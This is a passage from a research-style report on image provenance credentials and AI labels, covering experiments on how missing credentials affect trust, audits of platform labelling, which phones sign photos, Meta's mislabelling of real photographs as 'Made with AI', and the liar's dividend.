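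Feng and colleagues also raise the possibility that someone could deliberately discredit a genuine photograph by reposting it with a broken record, or by filling a feed with items showing a red "invalid" icon. This would work because, as their participants' comments showed, people judged the picture by the state of its record. One participant liked the colour change because it "indicated there could be a problem with the image", when it actually indicated a problem with the record. Yet participants rated their understanding of the feature at 4.1 out of 5 on average.

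### What viewers think a mark is telling them

A printed photo credit is a much older and simpler form of provenance. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025), in *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, tested whether it helps readers recognise a real picture. Four groups of British readers saw the same article about protests in California, from The Conversation, a news site written by academics. Each group saw either a news agency photograph or a matched AI image, with or without a note of its source.

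After deciding whether they wanted the site's weekly newsletter, participants had to say whether the image was AI-generated. Of those who saw the real photograph, 47.2% said it was when it had no credit and 42.9% when it had one. A similar share, 45.8%, identified the AI image as AI when it had no label, and 51.6% did when it had one.

These answers are close to what random guessing would produce. The question allowed only "yes" or "no", so 47.2% does not mean that almost half of readers were convinced the photograph was fake. The credit may also have helped less than the figures suggest, because with about 700 people in each group, chance alone could fairly easily produce a difference of 4.3 points.

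Neither the credit nor the use of AI measurably changed demand for the newsletter, which stayed between 36.5% and 39.3% in all four groups. Existing distrust of the outlet could partly explain the gap of about 10 points between people who thought the image was AI-made and people who thought it was real. To get around this, the researchers used the AI label as a nudge, since it raised the share of people who thought the image was AI-made. People whom the label pushed towards that belief rated the outlet's quality lower. The estimated effect on newsletter demand was also negative, but too imprecise to support a firm conclusion.

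Suppose that the belief does cause the whole 10-point drop, and that credentials on other sites led an extra 5% of readers to mistake a genuine unlabelled photograph for AI. This implied falsity would reduce newsletter demand by about half a percentage point on average, a modest loss for a publisher with a known name. A bystander whose video is the only evidence of an event has more to lose from each person who disbelieves it.

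Each participant in the British experiment saw only one image, so the experiment could not show whether a credit on one picture affects how people judge another. *Evaluating Image Trust Labels in a News Recommender System* (2025), a smaller study by Forstner, Lysova and colleagues, came closer to testing this by mixing labelled and unlabelled articles on one screen. In it, 202 people from Britain and the United States used a mock news site. Three times, they read an article and then chose the next one from four suggestions, two of which had a label below the photograph.

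One group saw a C2PA label. Two others saw an "Image Trust Score", one in colour and the other in black and white. The researchers modelled the score on the Nutri-Score, a grade from A to E on food packaging, and every picture with a score had an A. A fourth group saw no labels.

If a missing label made an article look suspect, people would probably avoid the two unlabelled suggestions. Forstner and colleagues found no significant effect of labels on which articles people chose, which is weak evidence against a strong implied falsity effect. About 150 people saw labels and made about 450 choices in total, so the study could have missed a preference of a few percentage points for labelled articles. People also choose news mostly by topic and headline, and may click on an article without thinking about whether its picture is real.

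Trust in the cover image did not differ significantly either, with averages on a seven-point scale ranging from 4.81 without labels to 5.20 with the coloured score. But trust in the chosen article was higher in all three groups that saw labels. The researchers call this a halo effect, in which a good opinion of the picture carries over to the article. It is unclear from the published results whether trust also rose for unlabelled articles, because they are not separated from labelled ones.

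The labels referred only to images, but 44% of the participants who saw them thought the labels showed how trustworthy the article was. Another 8% thought they showed how much readers had liked it. Participants could open an explanation with one click, but only 2% did so for the coloured score, 4% for the C2PA label and 6% for the black-and-white score. People who saw the C2PA label tended to overestimate how well they had understood it.

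Such misreadings matter for unlabelled media. A missing credential means only that an image's origin was not recorded, but viewers who read credentials as a mark of quality for the whole story may take a missing one as a sign of lower quality. Credentials would then work more like the "TRUE" stamps in the experiment by Pennycook and colleagues, which made people less willing to share true headlines that had no stamp. The results of Trattner and colleagues are consistent with this, since a label about a photograph's history raised trust in the whole outlet. The increase disappeared once their statistical model accounted for how credible people found the images, which suggests that the credential raised trust by making the images seem more credible. However, the experiment did not vary image credibility separately.

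### The BBC's tests

Since 2021, the BBC has studied how audiences respond to provenance information. *Media Provenance* (2024), a conference paper by Bevan, Earnshaw and colleagues, staff of the BBC and the Norwegian industry group Media Cluster Norway, reports that the effect on trust was "primarily neutral", with some instances of an increase. People who did not use the BBC trusted content on BBC News more when it had provenance information. Trattner and colleagues, however, found that credentials raised the credibility of images a little more among an outlet's existing users.

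Other accounts of the BBC's work have been more positive. Trattner and colleagues cite a BBC study, also from 2024, in which credentials increased trust among 83% of participants and 96% called them useful. Research Live's *Trust in news media could be boosted by including image provenance* reported on a conference talk by two of the BBC's researchers. The accounts may differ because the researchers measured different things. Many people will agree that a new feature makes them trust a site more, even if they rate the site about the same with and without it. Only a comparison of ratings can show a loss for unlabelled pictures, so the neutral result is more relevant here.

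The BBC also compared editorial photographs, stock images and user-generated content, meaning material filmed or photographed by the public. Without provenance information, people trusted user-generated content most and editorial photographs least. When all three carried provenance information, people trusted them equally.

Bevan and colleagues describe the information as an "equaliser" but do not give the ratings, which may have risen for the professional pictures or fallen for the bystanders' pictures. Amateur footage started ahead in these tests, so a newsroom that puts credentials only on its professional photographs might remove the bystander's lead without making anybody trust the bystander less. That loss of relative standing would matter if people were choosing between two conflicting accounts, but it would not be implied falsity, which requires people to believe the unlabelled footage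 itself less.

The BBC gathered feedback on its live trial of credentials on footage checked by BBC Verify from readers who interacted with the panel. These readers were probably more interested in provenance than most, and they were commenting on pictures that had credentials. Their feedback could show whether they valued the information, but not what they later thought of pictures on other sites. When Marcus announced the trial, she promised to publish more findings as they came. Bevan and colleagues list the effect of "the lack of consistency across sources" among the questions still to research. If some outlets show credentials and others do not, viewers will constantly compare the two, and that is when implied falsity would arise.

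### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have tested implied falsity directly, by showing credentials on some images to only some participants and then asking all of them to judge real images without credentials. Trattner and colleagues knew of only one other peer-reviewed study of C2PA labels and trust, by Feng and colleagues. Tests of AI labels, including one by Pawelczyk and colleagues and the larger study in *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, measured how labels affect judgments of unlabelled media, but only for labels on fakes.

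Their method would also suit credentials. Researchers could randomly assign participants to one of five versions of a feed of 40 posts, 30 with real photographs and 10 with AI images. After scrolling through the feed, participants would judge six of the real photographs that had no label, answering separately whether the pictured event happened and whether the caption was true.

The table shows the result of the formula for missing labels in each version. Each calculation starts from 63%, the average score that real photographs received in the experiment by Pawelczyk and colleagues, treated as a probability.

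| Version of the feed | A careful viewer's belief in an unlabelled real photograph |
|---|---|
| No labels | 63% |
| Credentials on 30% of real photographs | 54% |
| Credentials on 80% of real photographs | 25% |
| Credentials on 80% of real photographs and AI labels on 80% of AI images | 63% |
| No labels, but a general warning about deepfakes | Below 63%, depending on how much the warning alarms people |

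Lower belief in the unlabelled photographs in the second or third version than in the first would be the implied falsity effect, or something very like it. The main rival explanation is that credentials remind people of fakes and so make them more suspicious of everything. The share of photographs with credentials would help to tell the two apart. Suspicion set off by a reminder should be about as strong when 30% of real photographs have a credential as when 80% do, whereas a judgement based on the missing credential should be much harsher at 80%. The version with only a warning would show how far suspicion alone can lower belief.

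Participants should also judge some unlabelled AI images. Lower belief in those would be a benefit, which a platform would want to weigh against the harm to real photographs. The formula lowers the odds for both by the same factor, but people may be able to use a picture's content to limit the harm to real photographs.

The researchers would need to show each photograph with a credential to some participants, without one among labelled pictures to others, and in a feed with no labels to the rest. They could then measure how much having a credential raises the credibility of a picture and how much lacking one lowers it. Suppose that, on a seven-point scale, a credential raises an image's credibility by 0.09, as in the Norwegian, British and American experiment, and that lacking one lowers it by 0.03. Credentials would then raise average belief in real images only if more than a quarter of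 them had one.

The design should also separate justified from unjustified doubt. In half of the feeds, the unlabelled photographs could come from news organisations whose other pictures have credentials, and in the other half from private accounts. Participants who reasoned carefully would lower their belief in the photographs much more in the first case. If they lowered it equally in both, newsrooms' use of credentials would be causing unjustified doubt about photographs from private accounts.

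A further variation could test a simple remedy by having half of the participants read a line explaining that most phones cannot attach credentials. Afterwards, everyone would estimate how many real photographs in a hundred would have them. If unlabelled photographs lost less credibility among those who had read the explanation, mistaken beliefs about coverage would be a large part of the problem, and platforms could add a similar line to their labels. If not, the cause would more likely be a general preference for things with a badge, which an explanation may not change.

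The experiment would have to be large. If people discounted credentials as heavily as participants in the German study discounted AI labels, belief in the unlabelled photographs would fall by two to four points, even if 80% of real pictures carried credentials. An 80% chance of detecting a two-point fall would require about 1,400 people per group, assuming that individual ratings vary about as much as in the German study and that each person's six ratings are moderately similar. Five groups would need about 7,000 people, not many more than Trattner and colleagues recruited. The photographs should come from a pool of perhaps 60, so that the result doesn't depend on a few unusual pictures.

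A single session could still miss the most important effect. Participants who see the "cr" pin for the first time don't yet expect real pictures to have one, so they have no reason to be surprised when it is missing. That expectation would take weeks or months to form. Researchers could approximate this by having people use the feed for a few minutes a day over several weeks, with credentials becoming steadily more common for one group and staying rare for another. They could then test both groups on the same unlabelled photographs.

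## How many real and AI-made files carry a visible label today

In late 2026, a viewer will probably see a visible credential on almost no real photographs or videos, and an AI label on between a quarter and a half of realistic AI-made ones. Researchers have counted labels on AI-made media several times, but nobody appears to have done so for real media. The estimate for real media is therefore based on which devices write a signed record and how much of that record platforms show.

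### Phones and cameras that sign what they capture

Google's Pixel 10, released in 2025, was the first phone to sign every photo its owner takes. Lynch and Hanna (2025), in *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust*, write that this covers all photos from the phone's own camera app. According to IPTC, the signed record tags an ordinary photo as "computational capture" and uses a different tag for one edited with the phone's AI tools. Google said in May 2026, in *Making it easier to understand how content was created and edited*, that video from the Pixel 8, 9 and 10 would carry credentials within weeks. Jetstream's *Google Pixel 8, 9, and 10 to Add C2PA Content Credentials* (2026) adds that photos from the Pixel 8 and 9 were expected to follow.

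PetaPixel's *Samsung’s Image Authenticity Approach is Backward and It’s AI’s Fault* (2025) criticised Samsung because the Galaxy S25 attached credentials only to pictures that the owner had edited with AI and left ordinary photos unsigned. If a picture is known to come from that phone, a missing credential is therefore weak evidence that nobody altered it with AI, whereas on a Pixel 10 it would suggest the opposite. Hollister (2026), in *AI deepfakes are a train wreck and Samsung’s selling tickets*, reported after a session with four Samsung executives that the company felt little urgency about deepfakes.

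Apple's opt-in Reference mode uses the company's own format. Apple (2026) rejects the C2PA approach of attaching a record after capture, arguing that a failure anywhere in the editing chain could go unnoticed. The owner can switch between the ordinary photo and the reference version on the phone, and Apple has promised viewers for other companies' products later, according to Gregory. Until those arrive, the signature is of little use to someone who sees the picture in a feed.

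Darapaneni and colleagues note that Leica's M11-P became the first dedicated consumer camera to write C2PA records in October 2023. PhotoWorkout's *The iPhone Is Getting a ‘This Is Real’ Button in iOS 27* also lists Sony, Nikon and Canon as adopters. Even when a manufacturer adopts C2PA, most of its cameras may still not sign photos. Individual owners of supported Sony cameras have to buy a licence for $24.99 a year, install it and set it up before their cameras sign anything.

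No manufacturer publishes the share of devices in use that sign photos by default, but it is probably about one in a hundred smartphones. If Google has sold 15 million Pixels a year since the Pixel 8 came out in autumn 2023, and all of them are still in use and up to date, which are generous assumptions, then roughly 45 million of the world's more than four billion smartphones sign by default. Dedicated cameras and Apple's Reference mode add little, because few people own a dedicated camera or are likely to use Reference mode for everyday pictures.

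News organisations could label a much higher share of pictures on their own websites, since they control both the picture and the page. The BBC has the best documented system, but it signs footage that BBC Verify has checked, not everything it publishes. CBC/Radio-Canada and the German broadcaster WDR also hold certificates for signing their work. A certificate only makes signing possible, and there seems to be no audit of how many of these broadcasters' pictures reach readers with a pin.

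### What the generators write into their files

Most popular commercial AI tools now mark their output. For *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) tested ten of them on 21 September. They asked each tool for a realistic image and a realistic video of a person walking down a street, and got 17 files because three tools could not produce both. They checked each file for marks, then posted all the files publicly on Instagram, TikTok and X, and the videos on YouTube, which did not take images. After 24 hours, they checked whether each platform had added an AI label.

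| Generator | Marks found in the files | Uploads that platforms labelled |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | C2PA record, SynthID, visible logo on the video | 7 of 7 |
| Grok | C2PA record | 6 of 7 |
| HappyHorse | Metadata tag, visible logo | 3 of 4 |
| CapCut | C2PA record, visible logo | 5 of 7 |
| Meta AI | Metadata tag | 2 of 3 |
| Runway | C2PA record, SynthID | 2 of 3 |
| OpenAI | C2PA record, SynthID on the image | 4 of 7 |
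| Adobe | C2PA record | 4 of 7 |
| Luma | Visible logo only | 2 of 7 |
| Kling AI | Metadata tag, visible logo | 1 of 7 |

Fifteen of the 17 files had a mark that software could read. The other two, both from Luma, had only a logo. Platforms still labelled Luma's files twice, possibly because Instagram and YouTube also run detectors that do not depend on marks in the file. Adobe's two files had full C2PA records, but X labelled neither.

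Google says more than 100 billion images and videos carry its SynthID watermark, and names OpenAI, Kakao and ElevenLabs among the companies adopting it. Apple told reporters in June that it would also use SynthID to mark anything its own generative tools produce, according to TechTrendsKE's *Apple Adopts SynthID to Label AI-Generated Photos in iOS 27* (2026).

Viewers who want to check for such marks often have no detector to use. In August, Indicator, an online publication that investigates digital deception, looked for detectors from 13 companies and found them for six. The ten tools in the September test did not include any models that people run on their own computers, where marking is least reliable.

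### What platforms did with AI files that researchers posted

Nine platforms, including Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube, said in their policies that they check uploads for signed records or watermarks, according to *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026). Three rounds of tests provide some evidence of how well this works.

In its first audit, published in October 2025, Indicator published 516 posts with AI images and videos on five platforms. The platforms labelled 169 of them, about a third. Pinterest labelled the highest share, 55%. TikTok labelled only videos from its own AI tool, and Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generators.

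For the second audit, in March 2026, Indicator made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI and posted them to the same five platforms. The table compares the results with those of the September test.

| Platform | Indicator, March 2026 | Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | Not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | Not tested |
| YouTube | About 50% | 63% (5 of 8) |
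| TikTok | About a third | 59% (10 of 17) |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105) | 82% (14 of 17) |
| X | Not tested | 41% (7 of 17) |

IPTC worked out from the results that the March failures occurred because generators store the same information in different places and each platform checks only some of them. Meta AI puts a short tag in the ordinary photo metadata. OpenAI and Google use a C2PA record, but follow different versions of the standard. Instagram apparently read the short tag but not the C2PA record, while LinkedIn did the opposite, so it recognised everything from Google and OpenAI and nothing from Meta. Pinterest checked both places but could not interpret Google's version. Indicator reported that the device used for the upload also affected the results.

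Instagram's labelling rate rose from 14% in March to 82% in September, but the two tests used different generators. A fairer comparison uses only the September files from Google, Meta and OpenAI. Instagram labelled all five of those, TikTok three of five and YouTube one of two. Instagram therefore seems to have fixed most of its problem in six months, but the TikTok and YouTube samples are so small that their results could reflect either progress or luck. The file YouTube missed was an OpenAI video, although in March it had labelled everything from OpenAI.

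Instagram and YouTube put some AI notices only in the post's description, which takes one or two clicks to open. Seven of the 36 labels in the September test appear to have been there, six on Instagram and one on YouTube. The share of posts with a label visible while scrolling is therefore about 49% overall, down from 61%, and 47% on Instagram, down from 82%.

All these tests probably overstate how often platforms label AI-made files. The researchers uploaded files straight from the generator, with the marks intact. People who post AI content have often edited it, saved it from another app or received it from somebody else, which can remove the marks.

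### What platforms label in real feeds

To sample ordinary feeds, Rijsbosch and colleagues collected 10,722 public posts at the end of August by searching for 20 keywords on the four platforms. Fifteen keywords covered topics such as war, elections and disasters ("explosion", "migrants", "trump"), and five concerned AI itself. Three researchers then examined a random 500 posts by hand and judged whether each was generated or manipulated, and whether it was a deepfake. Following EU guidance, they defined a deepfake as realistic content that a viewer could falsely take for authentic.

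Researchers found 43 deepfakes among the 400 posts from the first set of keywords. Fourteen of these, or 33%, had an AI label from the platform or the creator. With so few cases, the true rate for such posts could plausibly be anywhere from 20% to 47%. The deepfakes in the sample with known view counts had a median of 160,000 views.

Labels were more common on posts that the researchers found by searching for AI terms, since somebody who writes "madewithai" under a video is probably willing to tick the platform's disclosure box as well. Labels are therefore least common on the content most likely to mislead. Across all the AI-made and computer-rendered posts in the sample, from cartoonish clips to fake war footage, 58% had a platform label or a visible disclosure in the picture.

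The 33% is also uncertain because the researchers called a post AI-made only if they saw clear signs, so they probably missed the most convincing fakes. If the makers of those fakes also avoided labels, the true rate would be lower. But five posts that the researchers could not identify as AI-made had an AI label, so some of the missed fakes would raise the rate.

In the full collection, 40% of Instagram's AI labels and 18% of YouTube's were visible only in the description. If labels on deepfakes follow the same pattern, a viewer who scrolls past without clicking would see a label on a little over a quarter of deepfakes.

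Earlier counts found similar or lower labelling rates. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite a June 2025 study by the research group AI Forensics, which found that about a quarter of top search results for common hashtags on Instagram and TikTok contained AI content. About half of that content had a label on TikTok, and under a quarter did on Instagram. Creators had applied most of those labels, compared with about 40% in the 2026 collection on the two platforms where this was visible. In the 2026 collection, the share of YouTube posts with a label also rose sharply after the platform introduced its own detection system in May.

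By 11 October 2026, the Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks American campaign ads, had found 220 campaign videos made at least partly with AI. More than 70% of them did not disclose it, Fortune reported that month. The group's method, described in its *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026), could bias this share in either direction. The group searches for ads that carry an AI disclaimer, which makes disclosed ads easier to find, so the true share without disclosure could be higher. It also follows news reports and watches for deepfakes, which makes it more likely to find ads that caused a scandal by hiding their use of AI, so the true share could be lower. The group says it has undercounted AI ads.

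A new Meta rule may soon push these figures up. *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that on 2 December Meta announced that realistic AI images, video and audio on Facebook and Instagram must have a label. Meta said it would limit the reach of undisclosed AI posts it detects and stop recommending accounts that repeatedly break the rule. Harrison Dupré doubts whether Meta will enforce the rule effectively, but the rule gives creators a new reason to disclose AI content, because they now lose viewers if they are caught.

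### One photograph on its way to a feed

The Pixel 10's camera app writes a signed record into each photo file. A photo taken on the same phone with a social media app's built-in camera is normally created without one.

To see the photo's credential in Google Photos, a viewer has to open the "About" panel and find a section called "How this was made". According to Google, the entry for such a photo reads "Media captured with a camera". The picture itself has no visible sign that this record exists.

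When she posts it, the platform may read the record without displaying the result. Andy Parsons, who leads content authenticity at Adobe, told Indicator in 2025 that many platforms use C2PA data only internally. This is slowly changing for camera pictures. Google said in May 2026 that Instagram would start labelling photos and videos that carry a camera's credential, including those from Pixel phones. Until a platform labels such photos, hers looks the same in the feed as one from any other phone.

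A neighbour saves the photo from the feed and posts it elsewhere. In the closest published test, Rijsbosch and colleagues uploaded AI-made files and then downloaded them. Most of the original records were gone. Only TikTok consistently wrote its own AI notice into the downloaded copies. The test did not include camera photos, but a platform that discards a generator's record on upload will probably discard a camera's record too. By this point, at most one platform has shown the photo's credential, and only to people who saw the first post.

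A platform that checks for watermarks can still label an AI video after the same series of reposts that removes the flood photo's signed record. In the download test, Google's and OpenAI's verification tools could still recognise files after the platforms had stripped the metadata. Google puts its SynthID watermark in AI-generated content, while an ordinary Pixel photo relies on its signed record alone. Everyday sharing therefore removes more of the evidence that a real photo is real than of the evidence that an AI file is AI-made.

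Sony's customers can get around the problem by uploading a signed picture to Sony, which issues a report on how the camera captured it, and putting a link to the report in their social media post. The link stays in the post whatever the platform does to the image. But the free plan allows one report a month after the first, readers have to click the link to see the report, and anyone who reposts the picture has to copy the link as well.

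### Putting today's figures into the formula

In a mixed feed of posts by strangers, the share of real media shown with a credential (a) is at most about 0.01, based on the device estimate. Reaching that figure would require every platform to display every Pixel's record, and the true share is probably a small fraction of it. The measured share of AI-made media shown with an AI label (w) ranges from 0.14 for Instagram in March to 0.61 for all the September uploads, and is 0.33 for deepfakes in real feeds. The table assumes, as before, that 80% of the feed is real.

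| Case | a | w | Odds of "real" multiplied by | Chance an unlabelled file is real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-made files whose makers avoid every label | 0.01 | 0 | 0.99 | 80% |
| Lowest platform result | 0.01 | 0.14 | 1.15 | 82% |
| Deepfakes in real feeds | 0.01 | 0.33 | 1.48 | 86% |
| Highest overall upload result | 0.01 | 0.61 | 2.54 | 91% |
| Original files from a source that signs nearly everything | 0.95 | 0.33 | 0.07 | 23% |

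For most of what people see in their feeds, then, a missing label should leave belief in a clip unchanged or raise it a little, so it is a mistake to treat a stranger's video as suspect because it has no credential. This conclusion does not depend on the exact value of a. With w at 0.33, a missing label would be evidence against a clip only if more than a third of real media carried a visible credential, which is over thirty times the cap on a.

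The hand-checked posts suggest that a missing label makes a post slightly more likely to be real. Of the 400 posts on war, elections and similar subjects, 43 were deepfakes, and 14 of those were labelled. This rough estimate counts the other 357 posts as real, although some were AI cartoons that nobody would take for footage, and assumes that none had a label. On that basis, 89% of all the posts were real, compared with 92% of the unlabelled ones. If the researchers missed as many deepfakes as they found, and platforms labelled none of those, the figures would be 79% and 81%.

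The first row of the table matters most for clips that may have been made to deceive, because people who make such fakes avoid labels where they can. A viewer who doubts a shocking clip learns nothing from its lack of an AI label, and would do better to check where else it has appeared or who filmed it.

Campaign ads fall in between. If fewer than 30% of AI-made ads carry a disclosure, and ads filmed with a camera carry no credential, a missing disclosure multiplies the odds that the footage is real by at most 1.43.

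The last row applies to a narrow class of cases, but in those a missing credential is strong evidence that a picture isn't what its sender says it is. Suppose a man sends a newspaper what he says is the untouched original of a photo from his Pixel 10, by a route that keeps the file intact. The phone signs every picture taken with its camera app, so an original without a record needs an explanation. The picture desk should ask him for one, because there are innocent possibilities. For example, he may have used a different camera app, or the file may have passed through a messaging service after all. If he has no answer, and 95% of such originals would have had a record, the chance that his claim is true falls from 80% to 23%.

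The same inference would not work for the BBC, even on its own website. As long as the BBC signs only material its checking team has handled, most of its genuine pictures have no credential, so readers learn little from a missing one. On social media, the inference fails for every newsroom. A newspaper that wanted readers to distrust unsigned pictures in its name would have to sign everything on its site and then tell readers it had done so.

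If platforms carry out what they announced this year, the labelled share of AI-made files (w) will probably rise faster than the labelled share of real files (a). Instagram's planned camera label would be available to the owners of about 1% of phones, while Meta's new rule covers all realistic AI content on two of the largest platforms. Unlabelled real footage would then deserve slightly more trust than it does now, but viewers would trust unlabelled fakes equally.

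## Cases where real footage was doubted, and people who cannot attach credentials

Almost no real photos or videos reach viewers with a visible credential yet, so a missing credential is unlikely to be why people doubt real footage today. The cases described here began with a denial by someone with a stake in the matter, a wrong answer from a detector or chatbot, or an AI label on a genuine picture. None began with a missing credential, watermark or label.

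### What set off the doubt

Denials by public figures get the most attention. In August 2024 Donald Trump wrote that Kamala Harris, his opponent in the presidential race, had used AI to invent the crowd in a photograph of her rally at Detroit's airport. Thousands of people had attended, and news crews had filmed them, but Trump argued that the polished side of her plane reflected no crowd. In September 2025 he said that a video of someone throwing a bag out of an upper White House window was probably AI-generated, because the armoured windows did not open. A White House official had already told reporters that a contractor was doing maintenance. Trump then said that if something really bad happened, he might just have to blame AI.

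Software has also led people to doubt photographs. In October 2023 the Israeli prime minister's office published a photograph of an infant's burned body after the Hamas attack. A free online detector classified it as AI-generated, and people shared that result as proof of forgery. Hany Farid, a digital forensics specialist at the University of California, Berkeley, found no sign that AI had made it. In August 2025 Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, misidentified a news agency's new photograph of a malnourished girl in Gaza, in answers to users, as showing a child in Yemen in 2018. Grok did not label the picture AI-generated, but anyone who believed the answer would have dismissed the picture as evidence about Gaza.

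The tactic of calling real evidence fake predates today's image generators. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar’s Dividend*, recall that Spain's foreign minister, Alfonso Dastis, answered questions about police violence in Catalonia in 2017 by saying he had seen "fake photos". The American mayor Jim Fouts dismissed recordings of his own derogatory remarks as "phony, engineered tapes", although experts had confirmed them. In Gabon, an allegation that a video of the president looking healthy was a deepfake helped spur a failed coup.

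Case reports like these show that people reject authentic footage and, if the doubter gives a reason, what that reason was. They cannot show how often it happens. Journalists write about presidents and wars, and the trade press covers complaints from photographers with large followings, but nobody reports it when a few hundred people decide that a bystander's real video is fake.

The reason people give for doubting a picture may not be the real one. Trump had a motive to dislike the Detroit picture regardless of how the plane looked. A missing badge might also make viewers slightly more suspicious without their knowing it, so the lack of cases where people cite one is only weak evidence that missing badges never cause doubt. It is even weaker evidence about the future, because few people have yet had the chance to get used to seeing badges.

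### Real photographs marked "Made with AI"

In May 2024 Meta began labelling posts "Made with AI". Its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions, had recommended giving viewers more context about manipulated media to avoid restricting speech unnecessarily. Meta added the label if the uploader disclosed AI use or if its systems found "industry-shared signals" of AI in the file.

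Photographers soon found the label on their own pictures. Peter Yan publicly asked Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, why his photograph of Mount Fuji had been labelled. Yan wrote that he had only cleaned up some spots in Photoshop, but he had used a generative tool to remove a rubbish bin. The label later disappeared. PetaPixel's *Instagram Photos Are Being Labeled ‘Made With AI’ When They’re Not* (2024) also mentions a video by the skater Julien Cadot, who did not know why it had been labelled.

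Instagram put its "Made With AI" label on pictures by the light-painting photographer Eric Paré after he used an AI program to remove noise, the grain in dark images. According to PetaPixel's *Instagram's 'Made With AI' Tag is Inaccurate, Misleading, and Needs to Go* (2024), screenshots of the same pictures were not labelled. Slashdot's *Meta Is Tagging Real Photos As 'Made With AI,' Says Photographers* quotes a TechCrunch report that a photograph of the Kolkata Knight Riders winning the Indian Premier League cricket tournament was also labelled.

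PetaPixel's writers then uploaded test pictures to find out what triggered the label, and published most of the results in *This is What Makes Instagram Flag Your Photo as ‘Made With AI’* (2024). Adobe's Generative Fill and Generative Remove tools replace part of a picture with AI-made pixels. The Spot Healing Brush is an older retouching tool.

| Picture uploaded to Instagram | "Made with AI" label |
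|---|---|
| Real photo, speck removed with Generative Fill | Yes |
| Real photo, speck removed with the Spot Healing Brush | No |
| Real photo edited with Generative Fill, then copied into a new document | No |
| Real photo, lamp post removed with Generative Remove | No |
| Image generated by DALL-E or Adobe Firefly | Yes |
| Image generated by the online version of Stable Diffusion | No |
| Screenshot of an image from Meta's own generator | No |

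The signed record seems to have triggered the label. Generative Fill wrote C2PA data into the file, while Generative Remove, which Adobe was still testing, did not. A photographer whose software had logged a trivial edit got a label that suggested the whole picture was synthetic. This is close to the reverse of implied falsity, because provenance data harmed the real photographs that had it. Photographers could avoid the label by deleting the record, which gave them a reason to do so.

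Andy Parsons of Adobe told PetaPixel that platforms should call a picture "made with AI" only if AI generated all of it. For edited photographs, he wanted viewers to be able to see the full record.

Social Media Today reported that people traded accusations and argued in the comments under work wrongly labelled as AI, and that artists and photographers had to justify themselves. Nobody appears to have counted how many pictures Meta mislabelled or how many viewers believed the labels, but the experiments on mistaken AI labels suggest that viewers generally follow them.

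Meta responded in July 2024 by changing the label's wording to "AI info", which people could click for an explanation, but the same pictures still got the label. It made the change because creators were surprised that minor edits triggered the old wording, according to Partnership on AI's *How Meta updated its approach to direct disclosure based on user feedback*, a summary of Meta's own account. In September Meta announced that it would move the label into the post's menu for pictures that AI had only edited, and keep it in view for pictures generated entirely by AI, according to PetaPixel's *Instagram is Changing How It Labels AI Content, Again* (2024).

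The September rule protects Yan's photograph, but as Meta described it, the rule depends on whether AI edited or generated the picture, not on how much the edit matters. PetaPixel's tester had also used Generative Fill to swap a dog for a kitten. Somebody could use the same tool to erase a person from a news photograph, and the notice on that picture would also move to the menu. Meta's change made fewer real pictures look fake, but it also made some deceptive edits harder to notice.

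DAIDAC's *Can We Trust AI Labels*, a Nigerian article, also argues that wrongly labelling authentic or lightly edited media can cast doubt on genuine work and, over time, on digital content in general. It recommends that platforms use finer categories and give users a way to report errors. It gives no cases, so it is evidence that the worry extends beyond American photographers, but not of how common the problem is in Nigeria.

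### The liar's dividend

The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the benefit that deepfakes bring to people who call real evidence fake. According to the Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, their theory is that false claims that real recordings are AI-made become more persuasive as the public learns how realistic deepfakes are. Education about fakes could therefore help liars, just as general warnings lower belief in true items.

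Schiff and colleagues ran five survey experiments with 15,287 American adults to test whether such claims work. Each participant learned of a real incident in which one of four politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, made an insensitive or embarrassing statement. All four were out of office, and the researchers cropped out news banners so that participants would not react to the outlet.

Some participants then read an invented reply from the politician that called the story misinformation. One version stressed that people can no longer tell what is true, and the other blamed political opponents and appealed to supporters. A control group read no reply. Everyone rated how willing they were to support, defend, vote for and donate to the politician.

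Two of the experiments, in February 2021 and November 2022, compared a written account of the incident with the video. The table shows how much each reply raised support, in standard deviations, compared with no reply.

| Politician's reply | Written story, 2021 | Written story, 2022 | Video, 2021 | Video, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can tell what is true | +0.19 | +0.24 | No clear gain | No clear gain |
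| Opponents are behind this | +0.15 | +0.21 | No clear gain | +0.14 |

Politicians can gain substantial support by claiming that a written story about them is misinformation. In the 2021 experiment, about 44% of participants who read no reply said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who read either claim of misinformation. Another of the experiments found that claiming the story was fake won more support than apologising and at least as much as a plain denial. Fact-checking could eliminate the gain.

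Video was much harder to deny, which is good news for people who film events. But the evidence is four or five years old, from before anyone could make realistic video from a text prompt. Between the two experiments, the share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes fell from 22% to 8%, and one of the two replies became effective against video. Chesney and Citron's theory predicts this change, but Schiff and colleagues offer other explanations. The 2022 experiment used a different survey platform and took place just after an election, when partisan feeling may have been stronger.

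The comparison between text and video is also inexact because the politician responded differently in each, calling the video a deepfake but the text story untrue. The deepfake claim may be harder to believe because it requires someone to have forged the video.

A false denial did not consistently lower belief in the incident and generally did not lower trust in the media. Some supporters may therefore have known the story was true and welcomed a reason to stay loyal. If so, better proof would not have changed their minds.

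### Whether a missing credential would help a liar

A politician who wants to dismiss a real recording could soon ask why it has no credential. But a missing credential is not evidence against an ordinary phone video today, because so few phones attach one.

A missing credential would be strong evidence of fakery only for a clip that claims to come from a source that signs nearly everything. A politician whose campaign signs all its own videos might try to exploit this by saying that an unsigned recording of the candidate must be fake. That reasoning is sound for a video that somebody passes off as the campaign's own, such as a forged announcement, but not for a recording that a waiter made at a private dinner, because the waiter's phone was never part of the campaign's signing system. Many viewers may not notice the difference between these cases.

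The argument would also be hard to rebut. Reporters could answer Trump's claim about the Detroit crowd by showing other footage of it. But a claim that a video has no credential would usually be true, so a fact-checker would have to explain why the missing credential means so little. That takes longer and requires figures on how much footage carries credentials, which few people know.

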